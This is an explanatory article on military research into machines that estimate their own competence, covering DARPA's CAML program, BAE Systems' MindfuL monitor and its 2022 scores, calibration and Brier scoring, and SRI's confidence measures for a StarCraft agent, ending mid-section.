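# Defense research on machines that assess their own competence and uncertainty

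## What it means for a machine to know its limits, and why the military asked

Competence self-assessment is a machine's estimate of how well it can do a given task under given conditions. Before setting off, a robot may estimate its probability of reaching a building, and an image classifier may attach a confidence to each label. People can then decide whether to send the machine, watch it or do the job themselves. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, opened a program on the subject called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), which is now complete. The Office of Naval Research has sought similar work, and researchers have since asked language models for similar self-assessments.

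### Which machine to send

A commander with several machines must choose which one to use and how much freedom to give it. Darkness or rain can make a dependable machine unreliable, and the machines of 2019 gave no warning when that happened. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), Jiangying Zhou, who managed the program, listed the open questions as when to let a machine work alone, when to supervise it, and which machine or mix of machines suits the job.

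In her civilian example, a rider on a rainy night can choose between two self-driving cars. One reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in those conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. DARPA's point is that the rider can now make an informed choice, but DARPA doesn't say which car to take. That depends on how many attempts the second car has made. If it succeeded in 98 of 99, a standard 95% confidence interval puts its true success rate above 94%, and the rider should take it. If its 99% is an extrapolation from 20 faultless attempts, the true rate could be as low as 83%, and the choice is hard.

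Without such reports, a person has to watch the machine. The program's solicitation, DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, calls this a poor "economy of force", the military term for assigning no more people to a task than it needs. Faster machines make the problem worse. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes an experiment in which algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff. Some of the plans were wrong, and Maj. Gen. Robert Claude expected people to keep checking every plan for the foreseeable future. If the software could reliably mark doubtful plans, staff could spend their time on those.

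*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that all six US armed services now use software from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017. The software finds possible targets in drone and satellite imagery. The sums involved have grown too, and the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

### Why testing beforehand does not settle the matter

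A test before deployment measures how well a system performs under the test conditions. The conditions of use may differ from those of training, which engineers call distribution shift. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb* gives the example of a classifier that sorts dogs flawlessly in bright daylight but might mistake a golden retriever for a black Labrador under a cloudy sky.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson's December 2021 account of an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. The program first used data from a sensor that searched at a slant for a single surface-to-surface missile. When it received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", though its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed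 the training data.

These figures come from a general's spoken summary. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account cannot show which change lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times later described the result as accuracy "in real conditions", a stronger claim than Defense One's description of a test with a second sensor.

The military often can't respond to a failure like this by collecting more data, as developers of driverless cars would. Defense One points out that the military may have a great deal of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

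A system's average accuracy can also mislead its operators. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) reports Bloomberg figures in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. These figures are second-hand and more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how Maven performs today, but they show why an operator looking at a snowy field would learn little from an overall rate of 60%.

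*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a longer test campaign could close the gap. Designers have limited time and computing power, so they build every decision-making program on assumptions about its task and surroundings. When an assumption fails, the chance of competent performance falls, often drastically, and nobody can list all the assumptions in advance. DARPA makes the narrower claim that the complexity of learning systems has made verification "increasingly unrealistic for end users". A soldier, unlike an engineer, can't run another round of tests when fog comes in.

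The software may also change after the test. Sandeep Neema of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, quoted in I-Connect007, said that existing assurance methods assume systems do not learn once the military has deployed them. An article in War on the Rocks extends the complaint to generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly.

Self-assessment is also vulnerable to distribution shift. The Air Force program's 90% figure was a kind of self-assessment, and the change of sensor made both that figure and the labels badly wrong. A machine's estimate of its competence needs testing under unfamiliar conditions as much as the competence itself does.

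### Doing, estimating, reporting and acting

The program in Simpson's example failed in two separate ways. It misidentified its targets, and its estimate of how often it did so was wrong. Four things can go right or wrong independently: doing the task, estimating the chance of success, reporting that estimate truthfully, and acting on the report.

In what follows, competence means how well a system can do a given task under given conditions, by a stated standard. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving doughnut truck that must cross a road network without being caught by a motorcycle gang. Its competence depends on the evaluator's standard, such as prompt delivery, undamaged doughnuts or few police tickets. The evaluator may be a dispatcher, the bakery's owner or the truck's own software. A usable statement of competence must also include the conditions under which it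 holds. The paper's sample statement specifies a range of 80 km, a load of 200 kg, a top speed of 50 km/h and ground sensors working between 0 and 30°C.

Estimating how likely an answer is to be right is a different skill from getting it right. A classifier that is right a quarter of the time and reports 25% confidence performs poorly but assesses itself accurately. An operator could still use that assessment, at least to decide to ignore the classifier's answers.

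Truthful reporting becomes an issue when a system's internal estimate can differ from the one it reports. In the Air Force program, the problem was the estimate itself, and nothing in Defense One's account suggests that the system reported a different one. A language model's stated confidence can differ from its internal estimate because the model generates that statement the same way it generates any other sentence.

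A person then has to act on the machine's output. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile in 2003. The crew followed the system's recommendation and fired, killing both airmen. The Royal Air Force inquiry found several causes, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation, so a better confidence figure alone might not have saved the aircraft. Kraus relays a more recent account from an officer who described agreeing with Maven's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A low confidence figure would be useful only if it interrupted that rhythm.

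### Chance and ignorance

A single probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty without distinguishing them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the task, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the system has not learned. More training data could reduce the epistemic kind but would not remove the aleatoric kind.

A small humanoid robot shows how easily competence and uncertainty can be confused. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes a Nao robot that can answer questions about its own chances of success. When asked to perform an action, the robot looks for a stored success probability, which is 0.9 for a short dance in the paper's example. If it finds none, it multiplies the success probabilities of the action's steps. For a basic movement it has never tried, it assumes 0.5.

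A report of 0.5 can therefore mean that half of many attempts failed, or that there were no attempts. If all seven steps of the dance were untried basic movements, multiplying their probabilities would put the chance of success at 0.5⁷, or under 1%. That figure reflects the robot's inexperience, not the difficulty of the dance. Multiplying also treats the steps as independent, though one worn shoulder joint could spoil every arm movement. Frasca and colleagues note that a distribution or a pair of bounds could replace the single number, which would distinguish an untried movement from one that fails half the time.

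The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If snow hides tanks from the camera, the uncertainty is aleatoric for that camera, and the commander should send another sensor. If the developers trained the model on too few snowy scenes, more pictures of them would help. The Bloomberg figures for Maven don't show which explanation is right, because York gives no success rate for soldiers in snow.

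### Before, during and after a task

A machine can assess its competence before, during or after a task, and the timing determines the assessment's use. Frasca and colleagues take this division from an Office of Naval Research program announcement. An assessment before the task helps people plan and assign roles. During the task, the system compares its progress with its expectations and estimates its chances of completing the rest, so that a robot crossing an unstable floor can change its route. Afterward, the system reviews its records to identify what went wrong and corrects the probabilities it will use next time.

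The doughnut truck's dispatcher needs all of these. In the example from Israelsen and colleagues, the dispatcher asks before departure whether to delay the run, asks again after any news of a closed road, and decides after the delivery whether the truck needs better hardware or software.

Most of the simpler methods assess the machine's competence before it sets out. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) warns that on complex or long tasks an advance assessment "can quickly become stale", which can lead a person to inadvertently push the machine past its limits. Updating the assessment during the task would address this, but only if the machine notices the change that made the old estimate wrong.

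### Scoring a self-assessment

Suppose two robots each face equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Both succeed at 95% of the easy tasks and 45% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. Robot A reports a 70% chance of success before every task, while Robot B reports 95% before an easy task and 45% before a hard one.

Both robots have perfect calibration, meaning that their stated confidence matches their success rate. Of the tasks given 70%, 70% succeed, and the same holds for 95% and 45%. But only Robot B helps anyone choose, because its reports also have discrimination, the ability to separate the tasks that succeed from those that fail. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly drawn success had higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure, counting ties as half. Robot A scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and Robot B scores about 0.80.

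The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes in both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. If a system reports *r* for a task whose true chance of success is *q*, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

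The term (*r* − *q*)² is the penalty for a wrong report. It is zero only when *r* equals *q*, so a system cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its estimate. The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from chance in the task itself and stays the same however good the report is.

Robot A's report is off by 0.25 on every task. It scores 0.0625 + 0.0475 = 0.11 on easy tasks and 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.31 on hard ones, an average of 0.21. Robot B incurs no penalty and averages 0.1475. A third robot, Robot C, has the same skills and can tell easy tasks from hard ones, but its estimates are far too low: 60% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones.

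| Robot | Report, easy tasks | Report, hard tasks | Calibrated? | Discrimination | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% | 45% | Yes | 0.80 | 0.1475 |
| C | 60% | 10% | No | 0.80 | 0.27 |

A Brier score on its own can mislead a buyer. Robot C has the worst score of the three, but a commander should still prefer it to Robot A. Anyone who has Robot C's record can add 35 points to each of its reports to make them match Robot B's. Robot A's reports can't be corrected this way because they don't distinguish between tasks.

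The Air Force program would have scored far worse than any of these robots. If it reported 90% confidence in every call and got a quarter of them right, its Brier score was about 0.61. Reporting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Calibration also depends on the mix of tasks. If a mission has four hard tasks for every easy one, the robots' success rate falls to 55%. Robot A still reports 70%, so it is now overconfident, although its skills have not changed. Robot B's reports stay correct as long as it can tell the two kinds of task apart.

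### Declining to act

A machine with a usable self-assessment can also abstain, declining to answer or act when its confidence is too low. Suppose Robot B faces 100 tasks, half easy and half hard, and refuses any where it puts its chance of success below 80%. It attempts the 50 easy tasks and can expect 47.5 successes and 2.5 failures. Refusing the hard tasks avoids an expected 27.5 failures but gives up 22.5 successes.

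Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, and an undone task does no harm. The robot should then attempt only tasks with a chance of success above 75%. Robot B does the easy half, for a net gain equal to 40 successes (47.5 less three times 2.5). Robot A, whose estimate is 70% for every task, attempts none. If a failure does only half as much harm as a success does good, the threshold drops to 33%, and both robots should attempt everything, so Robot B's extra information makes no difference.

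Refusing a task usually has drawbacks. When the task is to look for a wounded person in a collapsed building, a refusal leaves the person there unless someone else goes in, so the threshold for attempting the task should be lower. When a soldier takes over the refused tasks, the refusals use up the labor that DARPA hoped to save. A machine that refuses every task never fails, so a fair test has to count refused tasks as well as failures.

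## DARPA's competence program and BAE Systems' monitor for an image network

DARPA posted its solicitation for CAML on February 19, 2019, and gave bidders two months to submit full proposals. The agency wanted learning systems that could estimate their competence at a task, describe how they would carry it out, and put both into words an operator could understand. Bidders had to find general ways to add self-assessment to existing kinds of software, such as object recognizers and robot navigation programs. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, DARPA was not interested in solutions handcrafted for one application and would not pay for new machine-learning platforms.

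DARPA also decided at the outset to evaluate "the accuracy of the machine's communication of its competency" and leave aside how people perceived that competence. This order makes some sense, because researchers would learn little from testing how soldiers respond to competence statements if the statements are wrong. But DARPA justified the program by the promise of better teamwork, and accurate statements don't improve teamwork if operators misread or ignore them. CAML's own tests could not show whether operators would understand and use the statements.

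### Four areas of work and four contracts

The solicitation set out four technical areas. One, on experience, would give a system a memory of the conditions it had met, whether its users had named them in advance or it had discovered them itself. Another, on task strategies, would summarize the system's behavior as general patterns and identify what controls that behavior. DARPA's example, for a self-driving car, is the rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." A third would use both kinds of information to produce statements of competence. The car might tell its dispatcher that it has driven on 200 dirt roads, slows down on them, and should arrive on time in 85% of cases. The fourth was demonstration on military platforms.

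A dispatcher mostly wants to know whether the car will arrive, and knowing its strategies helps predict that. A success rate covers only the conditions the car has met, while a rule about dirt roads lets the dispatcher predict a late arrival on a road no car has tried. Julia Filiberti Allen adds in her doctoral dissertation, *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection* (2021), that people would have less confidence in a machine with a high expected success rate if its strategy looked random. She wrote the dissertation while leading BAE Systems' work under CAML, and it is the fullest public account of that work.

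Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* lists four contracts totaling $20.9 million. SRI International won $4.7 million on September 25, 2019, and went on to study an agent that plays the video game StarCraft. Raytheon BBN won $6 million on September 27. On October 10, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging won $5.4 million and the American arm of the British defense company BAE Systems won $4.9 million.

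The program extended beyond those four companies. Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* describes a CAML project, shared with two universities, on a robot that navigates outdoors. UT Austin was one of the partners, and its *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020) describes the university's part as modeling the competence of a robot's perception software in unfamiliar places. An Arizona university held a much smaller grant of $135,030, which ran from January 2021 to November 2022, according to Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project*. The $20.9 million is therefore only part of what DARPA committed to the subject.

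The contractors had three years for research. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that each contractor would end that phase with a demonstration on a platform it supplied. The tests would move to government platforms in a fourth year.

### Coverage, correctness, fidelity and reliability

DARPA called on its contractors to specify measures for checking a competence assessment. Israelsen and colleagues list four and express each as a question:

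- Coverage: does the assessment capture every influence on competence?
- Correctness: is the effect of each influence known?
- Fidelity: are the predicted levels of competence accurate?
- Reliability: does the machine maintain the level of competence it stated?

Suppose darkness, rain and mud on the lens each lower a robot's chance of avoiding an obstacle. A monitor that detects darkness and rain but misses mud has incomplete coverage. If rain lowers the success rate from 99% to 80% and the monitor reports that drop, it is correct about rain. It has fidelity if its forecasts for individual runs match the outcomes. Reliability concerns the robot more than the monitor, because the robot must keep succeeding 80% of the time after a forecast of 80%.

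Coverage and correctness do some of the work of discrimination. Robot A, with its 70% before every task, would have poor coverage.

DARPA wanted these measures for machines that did not use the assessments to improve their own performance. This restriction makes it possible to check a machine's forecasts of failure. If a robot stops whenever it predicts a collision, nobody can tell whether it would have collided.

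Coverage is the hardest of the four to measure outside a laboratory. To work out what share of the influences on competence the monitor found, an evaluator needs a complete list of them. In a simulator, the evaluator has this list because they chose the weather and the lighting. On a real road, the evaluator can only measure coverage of the influences someone thought to write down.

### Turning a picture into topics

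BAE Systems built its monitor, MindfuL, with the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MindfuL monitors another system without changing its behavior. In Allen's account, that system is a neural network with the structure of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Her team replaced the network's last layer so that it classified the path ahead as "blocked" or "free". A camera on a simulated ground robot supplied 800-by-800-pixel images, and a simulated laser rangefinder supplied the correct answers. The path counted as free if no obstacle stood within 6 meters.

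Allen describes 14 software components, several of which only store data or run the display. The core of the system first summarizes each image with a statistical method called a hierarchical Dirichlet process. The method is also used in text analysis, where a topic is a group of words that tend to occur together and a document is a mixture of topics. Here the "words" are small visual features extracted from the picture. The method groups these features into topics and describes each image by its share of each topic, so one picture might be 60% topic 3, 30% topic 9 and 10% topic 12. All the images draw on the same set of topics, so any two can be compared. Nobody has to fix the number of topics in advance, because the method adds more as needed to fit the data.

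The summaries take up far less room than the pictures. *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust*, an article in the trade magazine Avionics International, reports BAE's claims that MindfuL cuts video storage by a factor of 40,000 or more and that a year of video at 55 megabytes a second would fit on less than 2 terabytes. The claims are compatible, but the first is much stronger. A year of video at that rate takes up about 1,700 terabytes, which a 40,000-fold reduction would shrink to about 43 gigabytes. Fitting it into 2 terabytes requires less than a 900-fold reduction.

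Avionics International gives "dark", "rain" and "shiny" as examples of topics, which makes the method sound more like human perception than it is. The software finds groups of features, and a person or another program has to name them. In Allen's simulations, the software attached the word "volcano" to topic 9, which often made up a large share of images from an environment with lava. That label fits, but Allen warns that topics are not guaranteed to have a meaning people would recognize. Two years later, Babko-Malaya, Planer and Li (2023), who were working on automatic labels, wrote in *Assigning semantic meaning to machine derived competency controlling topics* that MindfuL's conditions "don't map directly into human level concepts", and that this limited the usefulness of the approach.

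### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

MindfuL keeps the topic shares of past images in what BAE calls a memory bank, along with how well the network did on them. When a new image arrives, the monitor compares its topic shares with the stored ones by means of relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i* in the new image and *q*ᵢ its share in the stored experience, the relative entropy is

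*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they diverge. For example, a made-up monitor might have only three topics and a stored record of a sunny drive.

| Scene | Bright | Dark | Rain | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored sunny drive | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Hazy afternoon | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rainy night | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.15 |

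For the rainy night the sum is

0.10 ln(0.10/0.80) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.10) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.10) ≈ −0.208 + 0.805 + 0.555 ≈ 1.15.

The hazy afternoon is close to the stored drive, and the rainy night is far from it. If the stored drive had contained no rain, its share for that topic would be zero and the formula would give infinity. Programmers usually avoid this by giving every topic a small minimum share. The result also depends on the order of comparison. With the stored drive as *p* and the rainy night as *q*, it is 1.36.

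Someone then has to choose the score that triggers a warning. Allen, quoted by Avionics International under the name Julia Filiberti, said that the operator receives an alert when the score is "statistically significant", but didn't give the threshold. One way to set it would be to score a large set of familiar images and choose a level that 99% of them stay under. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would then produce about six false alarms a minute on an ordinary road. They would probably come in bursts, since neighboring frames look alike, but an operator would still soon learn to ignore them. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more scenes that are new.

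Relative entropy has the advantage of not depending on the network's confidence in its own answers, which can be misleading. In the Air Force case, the target-recognition program kept reporting 90% confidence after a change of sensor had ruined its accuracy. Images taken from almost directly overhead would probably have had different topic shares from images taken at a slant, so a monitor of this kind might have raised an alarm before anyone relied on the labels. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody has published such a test.

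The check can also fail to flag an unfamiliar scene. A low score shows that a new picture has the same mixture of topics as an old one, but the two can still differ in something that matters. If the extracted features don't capture a thin wire across the road, a scene with the wire will get the same score as the scene without it. The monitor also uses the same sensor data as the network, so if the camera misses an obstacle, neither can detect it.

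A broken sensor can also make data from a familiar place resemble the training data less, so Allen saw detecting sensor faults as a natural use for MindfuL. An operator would still need other evidence to tell whether the cause was a dirty lens or an unfamiliar valley, and the two require very different remedies.

### Predicting the strategy and the result

A familiar scene can still be hard for the network, so MindfuL also predicts which "strategy" the network will use on an image and how well it will perform. A strategy here is a group of similar activation patterns, where an activation pattern is the set of numbers that the network's internal units produce when it processes an image. To find these groups, Allen's team compressed the patterns into two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar patterns close together. They then applied k-means clustering, which assigns each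 point to the nearest of *k* group centers.

Allen first tried this on a simpler machine that learned to chase a target in a two-dimensional game. She used the outputs of 702 internal units to sort the games into 13 groups, some of which had an obvious meaning. In one group the pursuer met its target head-on, in another it made an L-shaped turn, and it won every game in both. Some of this link between strategy and success comes from how Allen chose the number of groups, *k*. She narrowed it to six candidates and picked 13 because it best separated wins from losses.

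For the image network, one model predicts the strategy from an image's topic shares, and another predicts performance from the same input. Another component uses SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, to find the most influential topics. It might show, for instance, that the topic labeled "dark" accounts for most of a forecast of poor performance. This would mean that the prediction model relied on that topic, but it wouldn't prove that darkness causes the network's errors, because darkness in the training pictures may usually have come with something else, such as long shadows or wet ground.

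The monitor can do more in the field if it has access to the network. BAE told Avionics International that MindfuL must interact with the network during training, but that in live use it needs only the sensor data the network receives. From that data alone, it can predict the network's strategy but can't observe which one the network uses. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a stronger check. If the network normally uses strategy 1 in darkness but responds to a dark scene with strategy 8, which it otherwise uses only in sunshine, it is probably handling the scene badly. This check requires reading the activation pattern as it forms, which the maker of a sealed commercial system may not allow.

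### The statement on the operator's screen

BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) gives two sample messages for an operator. In one, the system has avoided obstacles in sunny, dry conditions 1,000 times with more than 99% accuracy. In the other, it has done so in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy, and the message ends "manual override recommended." BAE wrote both to illustrate what the program would produce, so the figures are not test results.

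They do give an operator the condition, the amount of experience, the success rate and a suggestion, which is most of what a good decision needs. With 80 successes in 100 independent attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 71% to 87%. But independence is a large assumption. One of Allen's screens labels a scene "suitable" and "familiar" based on 8,312 similar training images. If a camera had recorded them at ten frames a second, they would amount to about 14 minutes of driving, possibly along the same wall. The number of separate drives would be a better measure of experience than the number of images.

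One display shows live messages, and a second lets people review past experiences and label topics. The labels appear in later messages, so a careless label makes those messages misleading.

Allen explains the saving in labor with an imagined stack of 1,000 images that an analyst must search for airplanes. MindfuL marks 100 as unlike anything in the training set. It marks 10 of the remaining 900 because it predicts that the network will perform poorly on them. The network handles the other 890, and the analyst looks at 110 images instead of 1,000. The value of this saving depends on how many of the 890 the network gets wrong. If it gets 2% wrong, about 18 mistakes get past the monitor, and the analyst has less reason than before to look for them.

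### The scores of 2022

Michael Planer and Jennifer Sierchio of BAE Systems reported results from the second year of the program in a short 2022 paper. By then the task was for an AlexNet-type network to estimate the distance to obstacles so that a simulated self-driving vehicle could avoid them. Any obstacle within 8 meters required a maneuver. The team generated 80,000 images in Gazebo, a robot simulator, under conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of the images. They also began including data on the network's strategy and performance when MindfuL learned its topics, so that the topics would reflect what makes the task harder as well as what makes the picture look different.

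Planer and Sierchio use mean squared error as their working example of a performance measure. It counts errors of the same size equally, but for a vehicle the direction and place of an error matter a great deal. If the network puts an obstacle at 10 meters when it is at 7, the vehicle keeps driving toward it, while the same 3-meter error for an obstacle at 30 meters has no effect.

| Measure | What BAE measured | Stricter or coarser version | Looser or finer version |
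|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Correct identification of the conditions that control competence | Above 95% | No second figure |
| Correctness | Correct prediction of the network's strategy | 90%, naming one strategy | 100%, giving a distribution of strategies |
| Fidelity | Performance estimates within the expected band | 80%, with a few combinations of conditions | 99%, with the full set of topics |
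| Reliability | How often the network meets the operator's requirements | No figure | No figure |

In their list, Israelsen and colleagues ask whether the monitor correctly identifies the effect of each influence, such as how much rain lowers the success rate. BAE tested correctness more narrowly, by counting how often the monitor predicted the right group of activation patterns. Such predictions could be useful, but an operator who learns that the network will use strategy 4 still doesn't know whether the vehicle will hit a wall.

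The rise from 90% to 100% comes from a change in what counts as a correct prediction. When the monitor predicts a single strategy, each image shows whether it was right. When it gives strategy 1 a 70% chance and strategy 8 a 30% chance, either outcome is compatible with the forecast, so testing it takes many similar images. The score then depends on how closely the observed shares must match the predicted ones. The paper does not state this tolerance, and a loose enough one would let every forecast pass.

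Planer and Sierchio justify the looser version by the network's "intrinsic variability", which is partly reasonable. If a network really does use different strategies in the rain, a distribution describes it better than a single strategy name. But a standard network of this type always gives the same output for the same image, so the variability must come largely from differences between images that the monitor groups under the same conditions. A better set of conditions could in principle reduce it, so this uncertainty comes at least partly from the monitor.

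Even the 90% is hard to judge without knowing how often the network used each strategy. If it used the same one on nine images out of ten, a monitor could score 90% by always naming that strategy, without using any information about the individual image.

The paper describes fidelity as how often an estimate falls within the expected performance band, but also says that BAE measured it with the Brier score, which is a different quantity. The share of estimates inside a band depends on the band's width, which the paper doesn't give. Lower Brier scores are better, so BAE must also have converted its score somehow to reach 99%.

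The simplest conversion would be to subtract the Brier score from 1, so that 80% means a Brier score of 0.20 and 99% means 0.01. Whether these are good scores depends on how often the network is right. If it is right 72% of the time, a monitor that reports 72% before every image would score 80% without distinguishing between images, and a score of 99% would be remarkable. If the network is right 99% of the time, a monitor that always reports 99% would score 99%, and the coarse summary's 80% would be much worse than having no monitor. Planer and Sierchio don't report the network's success rate, so a reader can't tell which case applies.

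The two fidelity figures also come from different kinds of description, and the lower one may matter more to an operator. The 80% figure is for a high-level summary over a few combinations of conditions. The 99% figure is for a description that uses the full set of machine-made topics, which Babko-Malaya and colleagues found hard to match with human concepts. Software could act on the detailed description directly, for instance by slowing the vehicle, but a person who reads a BAE sentence such as "80 percent accuracy in rain" gets something closer in form to the summary.

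Planer and Sierchio give an example of a reliability requirement, that the network must detect 99% of obstacles in sunshine in time to avoid them, but they report no result. They also write that the monitor suggests an alternative when the network's likelihood of failure is greater than 99%. Taken literally, this means the monitor would not suggest an alternative in a scene with an even chance of a crash. They probably meant a failure rate above 1%, the more cautious threshold that the requirement implies. An operator would want to check the rule in the software, because a 99% threshold would make the monitor useless.

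### Simulated weather and a developer's own marks

BAE's engineers set the rain, snow and darkness in the simulator themselves, so they could check whether MindfuL had found them. A coverage score above 95% suggests that the topics track real differences in the scene, which isn't trivial for a method that starts without any names for them. The score doesn't measure influences the engineers left out. For example, real rain also leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the road, and a simulator contains these only if someone has modeled them.

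Half of the images were not used to train the network, which would normally allow a fair test. But the authors write that they measured the network's competence "on the training dataset", and they don't say which images produced the four scores. Networks usually do better on images they were trained on than on new ones. A monitor that learns about competence from the training images may therefore overestimate the network's competence on other images, and if the scores come from the same training images, they won't reveal the error.

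Even a clean split would not test the most important case, unfamiliar conditions, because both halves came from the same simulator with the same kinds of weather. A harder test would exclude every snowy image from training, then check whether the monitor raised an alarm when it first received images of snow and whether its performance forecasts fell as far as the network's accuracy did. The paper gives no score for the alarm, although detecting an unfamiliar environment was the capability BAE had delivered to DARPA in July 2020.

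BAE's own staff built the monitor, chose how to apply the measures and reported the results. This is common in research programs and doesn't make the figures false. But the paper cites posters and talks by the same team for details of the system and its evaluation, and it doesn't give the number of trials. That omission matters most for the perfect score. If 100% means 10 successes in 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 69%. If it means 100 in 100, the lower limit is 96%. An outside group with the images, the network and the scoring code could resolve most of these doubts in a few weeks.

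### The end of the program

DARPA planned tests beyond the contractors' own, on government platforms in the program's fourth year. It is not clear from the public record whether those tests took place. *CAML*, DARPA's page for the program, marks it as complete but gives no end date or final scores, and does not describe a demonstration or mention a military user.

Other sources help date the program's end but don't establish its outcome. If the program ran for its planned four years after the contracts of autumn 2019, it ended in autumn 2023. In March 2023, DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), an entry from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, still described the program in the present tense and named Lael Rudd as project lead, the role Jiangying Zhou had held at the start. Israelsen and colleagues also cite a 2023 technical report by Rebecca Russell, held by the Defense Technical Information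 Center, on a project called ALPACA. Charles River's project has the same acronym but a different full name.

In 2020, BAE Systems planned to show MindfuL in simulation and on prototype hardware before the end of the year, and Allen spoke of applying it to convoys and satellite imagery. The 2022 paper reports results only from simulation and ends with plans to improve reliability and to help control swarms of drones.

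The silence is weak evidence about whether the technology worked. Defense agencies often don't publish results on military platforms, and some research programs end without a buyer even when their methods are sound. But the public evidence for MindfuL still consists of tests on simulated images and scores that BAE gave itself.

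## SRI International's analysis of a StarCraft agent's confidence

SRI International, a California research institute with its own CAML contract, studied an agent (software that chooses actions) in StarCraft, a combat game where an early mistake may not matter until much later. SRI used numbers from inside the system, whereas BAE's monitor assesses a network mostly by the pictures the network receives.

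The agent learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment returns a reward, a number that is higher for better results. Over many games the agent learns a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each state. The agent also learned a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given state if the agent keeps following its policy. A discount factor, written γ, makes later rewards count for less in this total. Developers decide what earns a reward, so a high value indicates a good situation for a commander only if they chose the rewards well.

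### Five measures

In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) derive five measures from these two functions. They call this "interestingness" analysis because an unusual reading may prompt a person to look more closely. Each measure gives a number between −1 and 1 at every step.

| Measure | What it describes | How SRI computes it |
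|---|---|---|
| Value | How much reward the agent can still expect | The value function, rescaled so that −1 and 1 are the extremes over all recorded runs |
| Confidence | How strongly the policy favors some actions over others | 1 − 2*J*, where *J* is the normalized entropy of the action probabilities |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast value is rising or falling | The recent slope of the value function, squeezed into the range |
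| Incongruity | How far the latest step departed from the agent's estimate | Reward + γ × new value − old value, divided by the range of rewards |
| Riskiness | How much depends on choosing the right action | 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂) − 1, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two highest action probabilities |

Goal conduciveness reacts strongly to small changes in value. It is 0.71 when value rises by 1% of its full range per step, and 0.98 when value rises by 5%. Incongruity is positive when a step turns out better than the value function implied, and negative when worse.

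Riskiness is based on the gap in probability between the agent's two most probable actions. SRI wanted to use the difference in value between the best action and the worst, but this agent's algorithm doesn't learn a value for each action. The substitute doesn't account for how bad an action would be. If a policy divides its probability evenly between two safe actions and gives none to two disastrous ones, riskiness is −1, the lowest possible value, although half the available actions lead to disaster. In practice the measure is a second version of confidence, and Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the two will usually be similar.

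### Decided and wrong

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For *n* actions with probabilities *p*ᵢ, the normalized version is

*J* = −(1/ln *n*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Normalized entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when every action is equally likely. For four actions with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.030 + 0.138 = 0.168. Dividing by ln 4, or 1.386, gives 0.121, so confidence is 1 − 2(0.121) ≈ 0.76.

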